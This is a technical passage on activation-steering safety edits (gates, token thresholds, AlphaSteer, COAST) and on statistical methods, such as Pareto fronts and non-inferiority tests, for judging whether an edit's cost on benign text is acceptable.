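At higher strength, a gated edit can harm some kinds of benign text more than an ungated one. Suppose the strength is doubled, and the gate is 0.05 for 90% of benign tokens and 0.8 for the other 10%, which come from angry dialogue or from a dialect that the classifier associates with toxicity. Compared with the ungated edit at normal strength, the displacement is 0.1 times as large for the first group and 1.6 times as large for the second. The second-order increase in loss scales with the square of the displacement, so it is 1% as large for the first group and 256% as large for the second. Averaged over all the tokens, it is almost three quarters smaller, so the gate would look like a clear success in a test on mixed text.

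This case is realistic because the gate uses the same activations as the edit. A benign passage with a large component along the toxic direction is likely to open the gate. Toxicity labels that associate a dialect with the toxic direction can also make the gate open on text in that dialect. The studies of gates described here don't report results by dialect or for fiction.

A gate also cannot fix an edit that is destructive in itself. When Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues moved the addition from attention outputs to feed-forward outputs in Qwen2.5-1.5B, perplexity exceeded 100 and MMLU accuracy fell below chance, with or without DSAS. Measured toxicity was zero in both cases.

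**Token-level thresholds.** *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* describes a harder gate for each token, in edits that make a model more honest or more compassionate. Let $\rho = v^\top h$ be a token's component along a direction $v$ that points towards the wanted trait, and let $m$ be a threshold taken from a classifier. Tokens with $\rho \ge m$ stay as they are. For the rest, the paper compares two rules:

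$$h' = h + (s - \rho)\,v \qquad \text{or} \qquad h' = h + 2\alpha\,(m - \rho)\,v$$

Steer-to-Target-Projection moves the token to a fixed target $s$ within the range typical of good answers. Steer-to-Mirror-Projection reflects the token across the threshold when $\alpha = 1$.

The rules differ most for tokens near the threshold. Let $m = 0$ and $s = 3$, and take a neutral token at $-0.1$. The first rule moves it by 3.1 and the second by 0.2, so the second-order term is about 240 times as large under the first rule. Neither rule would have moved a token at $+0.1$. The fixed target is therefore risky for text near the threshold, because a tiny difference between two tokens can decide whether one of them gets the full edit.

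The paper's results fit this analysis. Both rules preserved general abilities better than plain addition, and the mirror rule was more robust. The fixed-target rule reduced capability in one setting, when it steered Llama-3.3-70B towards honesty. Its effect on neutral tokens is a plausible explanation. The honesty classifier was trained on 50 honest and 50 dishonest accounts of a past mistake, and a chemistry exam question resembles neither. This training doesn't determine which side of the threshold the question's tokens fall on, and the rule moves those on the wrong side as if they were dishonest.

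The corresponding safeguard for a toxic direction takes little compute. Before choosing $m$, a developer can compute $\rho$ for every token of a textbook and a novel and see what share of the tokens the edit would change.

### Making the edit vanish on benign activations

AlphaSteer has no separate classifier. It computes the displacement from the activation itself, using a matrix $\Delta$:

$$h' = h + \lambda\,\Delta h$$

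The matrix should make $\Delta h$ zero for benign prompts and equal to a fixed vector $r$ for malicious ones, where $r$ makes the model refuse. To use the method against toxicity, one would replace the malicious prompts with toxic text and $r$ with a vector that lowers toxicity.

Sheng and colleagues meet the first condition by construction. Let the columns of $H_b$ be activations from a sample of benign prompts. The *null space* of $H_b$ consists of all directions $u$ with $u^\top H_b = 0$, along which no prompt in the sample has any component. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span this space, then $P = UU^\top$ keeps only the part of an activation that lies in the null space, and $PH_b = 0$. Now write $\Delta = \tilde\Delta P$. Whatever $\tilde\Delta$ is,

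$$\Delta H_b = \tilde\Delta\,(P H_b) = 0$$

The second condition then determines $\tilde\Delta$. Least squares brings $\tilde\Delta P h$ as close as possible to $r$ for each malicious prompt, with a penalty on large entries to limit overfitting.

Because every malicious prompt has the same target $r$, the solution is simpler than a full matrix. Each column of $\Delta$ turns out to be a multiple of $r$, so $\Delta = r\,w^\top$ for some vector $w$ in the null space, and

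$$h' = h + \lambda\,(w^\top h)\,r$$

AlphaSteer therefore just adds $r$ to the activation, with a strength proportional to the activation's component along $w$. This resembles a gate, except that the strength has no upper limit and can be negative.

In a two-dimensional example, suppose the benign sample has activations $(2, 0)$ and $(4, 0)$. Both have a second component of zero, so the null space is the second axis. Let the malicious activation be $(3, 2)$ and the refusal vector $r = (4, 2)$. If we ignore the penalty, $w = (0, 0.5)$ meets both conditions, since $w^\top h$ is 1 for the malicious activation and 0 for the benign ones. A new benign prompt at $(5, 0)$ is also unaffected, because the guarantee covers every linear combination of the sampled activations.

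The edit still changes the activation of a maths problem at $(3, 1)$. Its second component gives $w^\top h = 0.5$, so the edit adds half the refusal vector. The construction didn't protect that direction because no prompt in the sample had a component along it.

A larger sample causes a different difficulty. Add two benign activations, $(3, 0.1)$ and $(3, -0.1)$. The sample now spans the whole plane and has no null space at all. One can still compute

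$$H_b H_b^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 38 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.02 \end{pmatrix}$$

and treat the second axis as null because its eigenvalue, 0.02, is tiny compared with 38. The same $w$ then gives the two new activations strengths of 0.05 and −0.05. The edit barely changes them, but it does change them.

Real samples are like this second case. Sheng and colleagues used about 14,000 benign prompts, and Llama-3.1-8B's activations have only 4,096 dimensions, so the sample almost certainly spans all of them. They treated the 60% of directions with the smallest eigenvalues as null. On benign test prompts, the other 40% held 96% to 99% of the activations' squared length, depending on the layer. The null directions held the remaining 1% to 4%, which is about 8% to 20% of the length. How much this component displaces the activation depends on how far it lies along $w$.

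**Results on maths and chat prompts.** The approximation worked well in practice. The table gives accuracy on 100 GSM8K problems, and its third column shows the effect of adding the refusal vector to every prompt.

| Model | Unedited | Refusal vector everywhere | CAST | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81% | 65% | 0% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96% | 1% | 0% | 95% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 79% | 0% | 0% | 79% |

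With so few problems, a drop of a few points in AlphaSteer's accuracy could have gone unnoticed, but it clearly avoided the collapse seen with the other two methods. On MATH, its accuracy was within 2 points of the unedited model's. Compliance with XSTest's harmless questions fell by 1 to 3 points, and on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares answers to general instructions, the win rate fell from 50% to about 48%. The models resisted an average of 21% to 49% of attacks without AlphaSteer and over 90% with it.

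The benign sample has to be large. With 3,000 prompts instead of 14,000, Llama's accuracy on GSM8K was 78%, and with 1,000 it was 46%. Compliance on XSTest fell even faster, from 91% with 14,000 prompts to 58% with 3,000 and 48% with 1,000.

The smallest sample shows that an exact guarantee for the calibration activations can give little protection on new text. A thousand activations span at most 1,000 of the 4,096 dimensions, so at least 3,096 directions are exactly null, more than the 60% (about 2,460) that the method uses by default. If the researchers kept this setting, the edit left all 1,000 calibration activations unchanged. The model still lost more than 40% of its accuracy on new maths problems. The larger sample's null space was only approximate, but it protected the model far better.

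Treating too many directions as null is also harmful. Raising the proportion treated as null from 60% to 99% lowered GSM8K accuracy from 84% to 33% and increased the share of attacks resisted by only about 7 percentage points.

Small samples may also explain AlphaSteer's weaker results on toxicity. In experiments by Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, it reduced the toxicity of Qwen2.5-7B only to 16.3%, which is worse than plain addition. They attribute this to overfitting, because $\Delta$ has $d^2$ entries for activations of dimension $d$. But with a single target vector, the fitted matrix depends only on $r$ and the $d$ numbers in $w$, so its size is an unlikely cause. A lack of benign text is a more likely cause if they built the matrix from the same few dozen sentences as DSAS, as their description suggests.

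Toxicity may be a harder target for this method. AlphaSteer requires the unwanted text to have a substantial component in directions where benign text has almost none. To protect novels with angry dialogue, a developer must add them to the benign sample. The directions that such dialogue shares with toxic text are then no longer null, so the edit loses some of its ability to act on toxic text.

### Choosing the least damaging displacement

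COAST, the steering algorithm of Nguyen and colleagues, applies no gate and leaves no activation alone by design. It asks which of the many possible displacements reaches the target at the lowest cost. Rescale the activation $h$ and the target direction $d$ to length one, and let $\tau$ be the wanted cosine similarity between the edited activation $x$ and $d$. COAST then looks for the $x$ that solves

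$$\min_x\ (x-h)^\top S\,(x-h) \qquad \text{subject to } \|x\| = 1 \text{ and } d^\top x = \tau$$

where $S$ is the second-moment matrix of activations on ordinary text. After the edit, $x$ is stretched back to the activation's original length. On a globe with $d$ at the north pole, the two constraints confine $x$ to one circle of latitude, and $S$ determines which point on the circle is cheapest.

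If $S$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, all directions cost the same and the problem has a simple answer. The cost is proportional to

$$\|x-h\|^2 = 2\,(1 - x^\top h)$$

so the best $x$ is the point on the circle nearest to $h$. One reaches it by rotating $h$ straight towards $d$ along a meridian, which is what spherical interpolation does.

The two methods part when ordinary text uses the target direction together with others. Take three dimensions, with $h = (1, 0, 0)$, $d = (0, 0, 1)$ and $\tau = 0.6$. Let ordinary text use all three directions equally, and let the second and third tend to rise together:

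$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The plain rotation gives $x = (0.8, 0, 0.6)$, with a penalty of 0.40. The penalty is lowest, at 0.33, when $x$ is about $(0.77, -0.23, 0.6)$. Moving towards $d$ also strengthens features whose directions lie between the second and third axes, and a small negative move along the second axis partly offsets this.

COAST finds such points by gradient descent. It computes the gradient of the objective, $2S(x-h)$, removes the parts along $x$ and $d$ that would break the constraints, and moves $x$ around the circle in the direction opposite to what remains. At the rotated point in the example, the gradient is $(-0.4, 0.6, 1.2)$. Removing those parts leaves only the 0.6, so $x$ moves in the negative direction along the second axis.

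In Nguyen and colleagues' tests of compliance with harmful requests, COAST preserved accuracy about as well as the plain rotation, and its small lead on the 100 maths problems was within the noise. They also report up to 20% better accuracy than plain addition when both methods change the target behaviour equally often. Most of that gain probably comes from keeping the activation's length fixed, which the rotation also does, and little of it from $S$. COAST did produce the target behaviour more often than the rotation. More steering at the same accuracy would be an advantage, because a developer could use a weaker edit to get the same effect.

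COAST can also increase the damage to uncommon kinds of text. The matrix $S$ averages over its reference corpus, so it gives little weight to a direction that only a few documents use. Suppose maths makes up 1% of the corpus and has a mean square of 4 along a direction that no other text uses. That direction contributes only 0.04 to $S$, while a direction with a mean square of 0.5 on all text contributes about 12 times as much. COAST would therefore tend to disturb the first direction rather than the second, which would harm performance on maths problems.

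Developers can fix this by choosing reference text that suits the model's intended use. Nguyen and colleagues note that one can estimate $S$ from text in a particular domain or give more weight to the features that matter most. For a tutoring product, developers could mix equal parts of web pages, textbooks and worked solutions.

The target $\tau$ needs equal care. To make text less toxic with COAST, one could set $\tau$ to the average similarity between benign activations and the toxic direction. Benign tokens near that average would then move very little, as they do under mean-preserving projection. A more extreme target would move every benign token a long way, and choosing the best route would only partly reduce the disruption.

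### Requirements, overhead and calibration text

| Method | What it needs | Overhead | Benign text used to build it | Benign tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAST | Steering vector, condition vector, search for a threshold | One comparison per prompt, then addition | Harmless prompts | MMLU, Wikipedia, GSM8K, MATH, chat prompts |
| DSAS | Any existing edit and a few dozen labelled sentences | Generation 2% to 6% slower than with plain addition | 32 non-toxic web sentences | Wikipedia, MMLU, reading, code |
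| Token thresholds | Contrasting answers to 50 prompts | One dot product per token | Only the well-behaved answers | MMLU, chat prompts |
| AlphaSteer | Refusal vector, 2,000 malicious prompts, thousands of benign ones | One matrix product per edited layer | About 14,000 prompts, 900 of them from MATH | GSM8K, MATH, chat prompts |
| COAST | Target direction and $S$ at each edited place | 0.9% to 4% | 100,000 tokens of web pages | Six short benchmarks, including GSM8K |

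None of these methods takes much compute to run. AlphaSteer's matrix product takes about 17 million multiplications per token and layer in Llama-3.1-8B, but a developer who stores $r$ and $w$ separately can get the same result with about 8,000. Because AlphaSteer's edit is linear, a developer can also build it into a module's weights when it acts on that module's output. Gates and thresholds can't be built in this way, because no fixed matrix reproduces a decision that depends on the input. Building AlphaSteer for Llama took 90 seconds, while training the model to refuse on the same amount of data took 20 minutes. CAST's threshold search took Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues between 30 minutes and an hour.

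A developer could also combine the methods, for instance by using DSAS to determine when to apply a displacement selected with COAST. The two need different calibration text, and the developer would have to test the combination separately.

Results on benign text are most trustworthy when the calibration text and the test text come from different sources. The DSAS researchers took their control sentences from RealToxicityPrompts and measured loss on Wikipedia, so the small loss shifts are not a product of calibrating on similar text. However, they chose the edit strength using the same Wikipedia and MMLU results that they report, so the absolute figures are probably a little too good. The comparison between methods is still fair because they applied the same selection rule to every method.

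AlphaSteer has the most overlap between its benign sample and its tests. The sample includes training problems from MATH, and the tests include other problems from the same dataset. The sample also includes 10,000 instructions from Alpaca, which are similar to those in AlpacaEval. No prompt appears in both the sample and the tests, but the null space protects directions rather than individual prompts, and similar prompts share directions.

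Sheng and colleagues tested how much this matters by removing all the maths from the benign sample. Accuracy on GSM8K stayed at 84% for Llama, but fell from 95% to 91% for Qwen and from 79% to 78% for Gemma. On maths prompts, the share of squared length that the benign directions cover fell from 97% to 92%, so most of the protection evidently came from directions that maths shares with other instructions. This is good evidence that the method also works on a subject missing from the benign sample, at least when prompts are written as requests to a chatbot.

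A textbook page is even less like the calibration data. AlphaSteer's calibration uses one activation from each prompt, taken at the last token, just before the model replies. Activations in the middle of a chapter may lie along quite different directions, and the guarantee doesn't cover them. Accuracy on chat prompts doesn't show whether the edit changes these activations, so loss on whole documents must be measured separately.

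A developer can repeat Sheng and colleagues' check for any method in the table and any kind of text. To check novels, for example, the developer builds the edit twice, once with novels in the calibration text and once without, and measures the loss shift on other novels each time. If the shift is small only when the calibration text includes novels, the edit will probably harm performance more on other kinds of text that the calibration text leaves out.

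## Deciding whether a safety edit is acceptable

No study has yet shown an edit that lowers toxicity substantially and costs nothing on every kind of benign text, so a developer has to decide how much loss to accept. A reasonable procedure has six steps:

1. Describe the intended use and estimate how often the unedited model writes toxic text in it.
2. Set the reduction in toxicity that the product needs and the largest acceptable loss on each benign corpus.
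3. Run every candidate at several strengths, including a safety prompt, further training and an output filter.
4. Plot toxicity against benign cost, discard the settings that another one beats, and compare the rest at equal toxicity.
5. Test the chosen setting on new data against the limits from step 2.
6. Check behaviours that loss and accuracy don't cover.

The developer sets the limits for an acceptable edit before seeing the results, because afterwards they could always choose a limit that their preferred edit passes.

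### Pareto fronts

One setting *dominates* another if it is at least as good on both toxicity and benign cost, and better on one of them. The settings that no other setting dominates form the *Pareto front*. The published results for GPT-2 medium give a small example, with ProFS on different layers and DPO as a competitor:

| Setting | Toxicity | Loss shift on WikiText-2 | On the front? |
|---|---|---|---|
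| Unedited | 48.0% | 0 | Yes |
| DPO | 36.4% | 0.005 | Yes |
| ProFS, layers 5–15 | 44.8% | 0.012 | No, DPO dominates it |
| ProFS, layers 10–20 | 32.0% | 0.022 | Yes |
| ProFS, layers 15–24 | 26.8% | 0.090 | Yes |
| ProFS, layers 1–10 | 74.6% | 0.257 | No, every other setting dominates it |

Anyone who cares only about these two measures has no reason to choose a dominated setting. The front shows how much performance on benign text worsens with each further reduction in toxicity, but it doesn't determine which of the other four settings is best. Moving from the unedited model to DPO worsens performance by about 0.0004 nats for each point of toxicity removed. Moving from ProFS on layers 10–20 to ProFS on layers 15–24 worsens it by 0.013 nats per point, about 30 times as much.

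Each Pareto front uses one measure of performance on benign text. A setting on the front for Wikipedia loss may be dominated when performance is measured by GSM8K accuracy or loss on novels, so each measure needs its own plot. Because of sampling error, a setting just behind the front might be on it with different prompts. Resampling the prompts and documents shows how often each setting is on the front.

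### Comparing methods at equal toxicity

Two methods on the Pareto front can be hard to compare if one lowers toxicity more and the other does less harm to performance on benign text. Adjusting their strengths until both reach the same toxicity lets us compare them by that harm alone.

On Llama3.1-8B, GLOSS lowered toxicity more than DPO but also raised the loss more, by 0.14 nats compared with 0.10. GLOSS would need only 84% of its reduction in toxicity to match DPO. If toxicity falls in proportion to edit strength and the loss rises with the square of that strength, this weaker edit would raise the loss by about 0.097 nats, nearly the same as DPO. On Gemma2-9B, where DPO lowered the loss, the same calculation puts GLOSS about 0.08 nats worse than DPO. These are rough estimates, and running GLOSS at several strengths would replace them with measurements.

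Choosing an edit's strength on the same data used to report its results makes the method look better than it is. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by splitting its test instructions in half, picking the best strength on one half and scoring it on the other.

The random sample used to build an edit can also change how candidate edits rank. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Amogh Singh (2026) compared two compression methods, GPTQ and AWQ, using each of five random draws of calibration text. Changing the draw reversed the ranking in 5 of 8 combinations of model and benchmark. An edit built from a few hundred sentence pairs could be just as sensitive, so when edits score closely, a developer should rebuild each one from several samples.

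### Prompts, training and filters as competitors

An activation edit has to beat other ways of controlling a model's output, as well as other activation edits. *AxBench* compared steering methods with prompting and fine-tuning on two Gemma-2 models. Each method had to work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers to ordinary instructions, and a judge model rated how well each answer used the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent text. Prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning. Only one steering method, a trained one that Wu and colleagues introduce, was competitive with them.

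This result may not carry over to toxicity, because adding a concept is a different task from suppressing one. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, also object that *AxBench* rewards a model for including the concept even where it makes no sense, so it is unclear whether steering changed only what it should. Some direct evidence on toxicity comes from Qwen3-8B, where the safety instruction used as a baseline for GLOSS reduced toxicity a little over half as much as GLOSS did.

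The alternatives have costs in different places, so loss on a fixed text can't rank them all:

| Method | Where its cost appears | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Activation edit | Every token it acts on | Loss and accuracy with the edit on |
| Safety prompt | Longer input, more cautious answers | Accuracy and refusals with the prompt in place |
| Fine-tuning | All the weights it changes, plus training | Loss and accuracy of the new model |
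| Output filter | Blocked harmless answers, retries, delay | Share of harmless requests that still get a good answer |

Safety methods can be compared by the share of benign requests that end in a good answer. Suppose an output filter wrongly blocks 0.3% of correct maths solutions and an edit makes 0.5% of them wrong. The filter is then better for students, although the developer pays for the extra computation. A safety prompt combined with a weak edit may also reach a toxicity target that would otherwise need a strong edit. Since the loss rises with the square of the edit's strength, the weak edit could harm benign performance much less.

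### What a single score conceals

A single score for toxicity and cost would make the choice easy, and Shaik and colleagues propose one. Their Toxicity-Perplexity Harmonic (TPH) score is

$$\mathrm{TPH} = \frac{2\,T R}{T + R}, \qquad R = \frac{1}{1+|P|}$$

where $T$ is the relative reduction in toxicity and $P$ the relative change in perplexity. When perplexity rises, $R$ is the old perplexity divided by the new one, which equals $e^{-\Delta L}$. The harmonic mean is low whenever either part is low. One of their baselines, which switches off all neurons associated with toxicity, eliminated toxic output from LLaMA-2 but raised perplexity from 6.23 to about 43,500. Its score was 0.03%, so TPH does catch a model that an edit has destroyed.

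It is much less reliable for moderate damage. EigenShift, the authors' own edit of the output matrix, lowered LLaMA-2's toxicity from 11.13% to 4.71% and raised its perplexity from 6.23 to 9.84. That gives $T = 0.577$ and $R = 0.633$, and a score of 60.4%, the best of the four methods they tested on that model. The abstracted score gives no hint that the loss rose by 0.46 nats per token, more than twice the usual cost of removing a toxic subspace. Very different edits would get the same score:

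| Edit | Toxicity reduction | Perplexity | Loss shift | TPH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical, no cost | 43% | unchanged | 0 | 60% |
| EigenShift on LLaMA-2 | 58% | +58% | 0.46 | 60% |
| Hypothetical, no toxicity left | 100% | +131% | 0.84 | 60% |

A tutoring company might accept the first of these edits and would surely reject the third.

The score can also be higher for the more damaging of two edits. On Mistral, AurA lowered toxicity by 32% and raised perplexity by 32%, for a score of 44.7%. EigenShift lowered toxicity by 53% and raised perplexity by 58%, for a score of 57.7%. If the limit on the rise in perplexity were 40%, only AurA would be acceptable.

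This happens because the formula trades toxicity reduction against perplexity at a fixed rate, regardless of what developers need. For an edit that removes 30% of toxicity without changing perplexity, one extra percentage point of reduction offsets a rise in perplexity of almost 11%. Few developers would knowingly accept that trade. The absolute value causes a smaller problem, since a fall in perplexity on benign text lowers the score as much as an equal rise.

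Other harmonic means, including the one that *AxBench* takes of its judge's three ratings, also let a gain in one score offset a loss in another, each at its own rate. A composite score can help sort a long list of candidates, but the decision should be based on the separate scores.

### What the reduction in toxicity is worth

A developer can state openly how much performance on benign text they will give up for a given reduction in toxic output, based on estimates of how often toxic output occurs in the intended use, how bad it is, and who would be affected by the lost performance.

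Standard benchmarks don't measure how often a deployed model gives toxic replies. The challenge prompts from RealToxicityPrompts are meant to provoke toxic text, and a model that gives toxic replies to almost half of them may give only one in 100,000 replies to a child's maths questions. Suppose a maths tutor has that rate and writes a million replies a day, half of them solutions to problems. An edit that halves the rate prevents 5 toxic replies a day. If it also lowers accuracy by half a percentage point, it causes 2,500 more wrong solutions a day. The edit is worthwhile only if one toxic reply is at least as bad as 500 wrong solutions.

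A story-writing service of the same size might produce toxic text in one reply in 500 and only 20,000 maths solutions a day. There, the same edit would prevent 1,000 toxic replies a day and cause 100 wrong solutions. The ratio of toxic replies prevented to wrong solutions caused is 5,000 times higher than for the previous service, although the model, the edit and the benchmark scores are the same.

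Toxic replies are hard to count when they are rare. The tutor gives a million replies a day, of which at most 10 are toxic. A classifier that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000 will flag about 1,000 harmless replies a day, so people have to read the flagged replies to find the toxic ones. They should also read a random sample of the unflagged replies, because the classifier misses some toxic ones. If they find no toxic replies in a sample of $n$, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the toxic rate among unflagged replies is below about $3/n$.

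Counting toxic replies also treats them all as equally harmful. A slur aimed at a pupil is far worse than a swear word in a villain's speech, which a user writing fiction may have asked for. If an edit mostly removes fictional swearing like this, the drop in toxicity score overstates the edit's benefit, and some of what it removes is text that users wanted. Sorting a few hundred toxic replies by severity can show which kinds the edit removes.

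A safety edit may help some people and harm others. Less toxic text benefits targets of abuse, but the edit may make the model worse for students with harder maths problems, novelists, or speakers of a dialect that toxicity labels associate with abuse. PPLM's uneven effect on tweets shows that detoxification can do the most harm to groups it should protect. A small loss for everyone and a large loss for one group can produce the same average over users, although most people would consider the second less fair.

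Some developers and researchers hold that a safety measure must barely reduce a model's performance, because otherwise nobody will adopt it. Companies compete on benchmark scores and users notice wrong answers, but the people who would have to accept the lower performance often don't see the harm that a safety measure prevents. With open-weight models, anyone who dislikes an edit can go back to the original weights. On this view, an edit that halves toxicity but lowers accuracy by two points may prevent less harm than one that cuts toxicity by a fifth without lowering accuracy, because people will actually use the second.

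Others, however, consider some lost performance acceptable. Developers already accept such losses for other reasons. When Kübler and colleagues tested compressed models on a suite of demanding benchmarks, storing the weights in 4 bits lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points on Llama-3.1 8B and by 0.9 points on Mistral Small. They note that a compressed model can still be useful because it costs less to run. If a developer will give up a point of accuracy to save memory, it is hard to argue that protecting people from abuse justifies no loss at all. People harmed by toxic text often have no say in which model someone else uses, so the market may undervalue their protection.

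The two positions partly answer different questions, since one concerns what people will adopt and the other what they ought to accept. Keeping the loss of performance on benign text small matters most for a method meant for general release, where each user decides whether to keep it. A company that runs its own service can impose a loss on its users, and it should do so where toxic output is frequent or severe. Neither position justifies the loss if another setting reaches the same toxicity with a smaller one.

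### Non-inferiority on GSM8K

A developer can decide whether a safety edit is acceptable with a *non-inferiority test*, which medical researchers use to check whether a cheaper drug is nearly as good as the standard one. The developer first sets a non-inferiority margin $m$, the largest acceptable drop in performance on benign text. The edit passes only if the data rule out a drop of $m$ or more.

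For GSM8K, the calculation uses the paired counts of problems lost ($b$) and gained ($c$) among $N$ problems:

$$\hat\delta = \frac{c-b}{N}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{N}\,}, \qquad \text{bound} = \hat\delta - 1.645\,\mathrm{SE}$$

The edit passes if the lower bound of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy is above $-m$.

Suppose a developer accepts a drop in accuracy of up to 2 percentage points and uses the full test set of 1,319 problems. If the edited model fails 60 problems that the original solved and solves 53 that the original failed, accuracy changes by −0.5 points. The standard error is 0.8 points and the lower bound is −1.9, so the edit passes. If the developer uses only 100 problems, and the corresponding counts are 7 and 6, accuracy changes by −1 point. The standard error is 3.6 points and the lower bound is −6.9, so the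 developer can't tell whether the edit is harmless or lowered accuracy by several points.

Many reports would describe both results as "no significant drop". That phrase means only that chance could plausibly explain the losses, which is often the case when the test is small. The table adds two more hypothetical results. The $p$-values come from the one-sided McNemar test.

| Problems | Lost | Gained | Change | $p$-value for a drop | 95% bound | Verdict at 2 points |
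|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,319 | 60 | 53 | −0.5 | 0.29 | −1.9 | Pass |
| 100 | 7 | 6 | −1.0 | 0.50 | −6.9 | Undecided |
| 100 | 12 | 5 | −7.0 | 0.07 | −13.7 | Undecided |
| 10,000 | 450 | 380 | −0.7 | 0.008 | −1.2 | Pass |

The result with 12 losses is not significant at the 5% level, although accuracy fell by 7 points. The drop in the largest test is significant but clearly smaller than the margin. Judging the edits by significance alone would therefore mean accepting the first and rejecting the second, the opposite of what a developer who can tolerate a 2-point drop needs.

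Both patterns occur in practice. *SemanticFold* (2026), which shortens the sequence of vectors a model has to process, reports a drop of 5.3 points for one setting on Qwen3-1.7B. The confidence interval ran from −15.3 to +4.3 points, so the result is compatible with both no change and severe damage. Perplexity improved from 14.6 to 12.4 at that setting, so checking perplexity would not have revealed a problem. Kübler and colleagues found that storing part of Llama-3.1 8B's working memory at lower precision lowered the average score by 0.79 points. With about 25,000 questions, this drop was highly significant, and their paper presents it as damage that a fixed 2% rule would miss. But the standard error was 0.19, which puts the bound at −1.1 points. A developer with a 2-point margin on this average could accept the change knowing that it does some harm.

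#### How many problems the test needs

The required number of problems depends on the margin and on the share $p_d$ of problems that change outcome. If the edit truly has no effect on accuracy, then for an 80% chance of passing it is

$$N = \left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{m}\right)^2 p_d$$

Amogh Singh uses this formula with rates from published results for compressed models. On GSM8K, a typical compressed model changes the outcome of 7.7% of problems, which requires 1,184 problems for a 2-point margin. A quarter of the comparisons had rates of at least 19.8%, which requires 3,068, more than twice the size of the test set. (The paper presents these as numbers for a two-sided test of equivalence, but they give 80% power only for the one-sided test used here. A two-sided test would pass about 60% of the time.)

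In the worked example, 8.6% of problems changed outcome, so the full test set is barely large enough for a 2-point margin. A harmless edit would pass about 80% of the time, and one that lowers true accuracy by half a percentage point would pass about 59% of the time. With only 100 problems, the edited model would have to solve at least four more than the original to pass, and a harmless edit would do so only about one time in seven. Halving the margin to 1 point quadruples the number of problems needed, to about 5,300. A developer who needs this margin has to add problems from other maths tests.

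A pass as narrow as −1.9 is also fragile, because two more lost problems would have put the bound just past −2. When Kübler and colleagues reran an unchanged model, or ran it on different hardware or software, 1.3% to 2.8% of its answers switched between right and wrong, which would be 17 to 37 problems on GSM8K. The developer should therefore decide in advance how many runs to average, and not repeat the test until it passes.

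The method for extracting answers also has to stay the same before and after the edit. In an exploratory check, Amogh Singh changed only the program that extracts the final answer, and one model's GSM8K accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6% on identical output.

Amogh Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and found that none stated a margin in advance or released the individual results needed to check the claim. By the paper's approximate calculation, only one of the 11 claims that gave enough detail to judge used too few questions for a 2-point margin. The paper also reanalysed 1,707 public comparisons between compressed and original models, in two sets. In the older set, 69% of the comparisons could neither establish equivalence within 2 points nor detect a difference. The same was true of 78% in the newer set.

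The same test works for loss. Suppose the limit is an increase of 0.03 nats, and loss rises by an average of 0.02 nats across 400 documents, with a standard error of 0.0025. The upper 95% bound is 0.024, so the edit passes. A limit on loss can't replace the limit on accuracy, because loss and accuracy don't always change together.

### A limit for every corpus

An edit can meet a limit on the average increase in loss across corpora and still exceed that limit on one of them. Suppose an edit raises the loss by 0.01 nats on Wikipedia, 0 on algebra chapters, 0.03 on anatomy chapters, 0.02 on novels and 0.14 on tweets in African American English. The average increase is 0.04, which meets a limit of 0.05, but perplexity on the tweets rises by 15%.

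Damage to a model seldom affects all tasks equally. In one experiment, Wang and Bagci predicted how well a compressed model would keep its abilities. Their errors were 44% to 46% smaller when they accounted for which tasks had proved fragile under random damage than when they assumed the same decline on every task. They studied compression, but removing a few directions is unlikely to affect tasks more evenly than compression does.

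Pooling results across benchmarks can miss a decline, as Kübler and colleagues show with Llama-3.1 8B. Storing the model's weights in 8 bits lowered average accuracy over six benchmarks by only 0.11 points. A *pooled* test, which adds up losses and gains over all the benchmarks, was not significant ($p = 0.21$). A *max-drop* test, which takes the benchmark with the strongest evidence of a decline and simulates how strong that evidence would be by chance alone, gave $p = 0.014$. In their simulations, the pooled test was better at detecting damage across all tasks, and the max-drop test was better when the damage affected only one.

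The simplest approval rule requires an edit to pass a separate non-inferiority test on every corpus. This rule needs no correction for multiple tests. If the true damage exceeds the limit on even one corpus, the edit can be approved only if it passes that corpus's test by mistake, which happens at most 5% of the time. However, the rule rejects harmless edits more often than a single test would. If five independent tests each pass a harmless edit 80% of the time, the edit passes all five only about a third of the time. Raising that overall rate to 80% requires about 1.8 times as much data for each test.

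The average increase in loss across corpora needs a limit, as well as the increase on each one. If loss may rise by up to 0.05 nats on each corpus, an edit could raise it by 0.04 on all of them, which may be too much for the product. The limits can differ between corpora, so a maths tutor might have a limit of 0.01 nats on worked solutions and 0.05 on novels. Documents whose activations have a large component along the toxic direction should form a group with its own limit.

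### What tests of ability miss

An edit can pass every limit on loss and accuracy and still change how a model behaves towards its users. Ong and colleagues measured such changes in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B across 67 behaviours, such as giving examples, showing empathy and admitting uncertainty. They steered each model along one behaviour's direction at a time, at five strengths. A judge model scored the answers to 96 prompts for all 67 behaviours, and the researchers fitted a line to each score against steering strength. Steering one behaviour had a statistically significant side effect on another in 33% to 50% of pairs, or about 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour.

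The edit strengths were limited so that the perplexity of the answers, as scored by the unedited model, rose by at most 20%. The side effects thus appeared in fluent text that had passed a common quality check. The reported changes are measured from the strongest negative edit to the strongest positive one, so an edit in one direction would typically cause about half the reported change.

A safety edit can have side effects even when its direction is nearly at right angles to the directions for other behaviours, so the angle alone is not enough to clear it. Ong and colleagues found that similarity between directions explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. Side effects also often depend on which of two behaviours is steered, which a symmetric measure like similarity cannot capture. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while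 steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. When two behaviours significantly affected each other, the effects had opposite signs 18% to 26% of the time.

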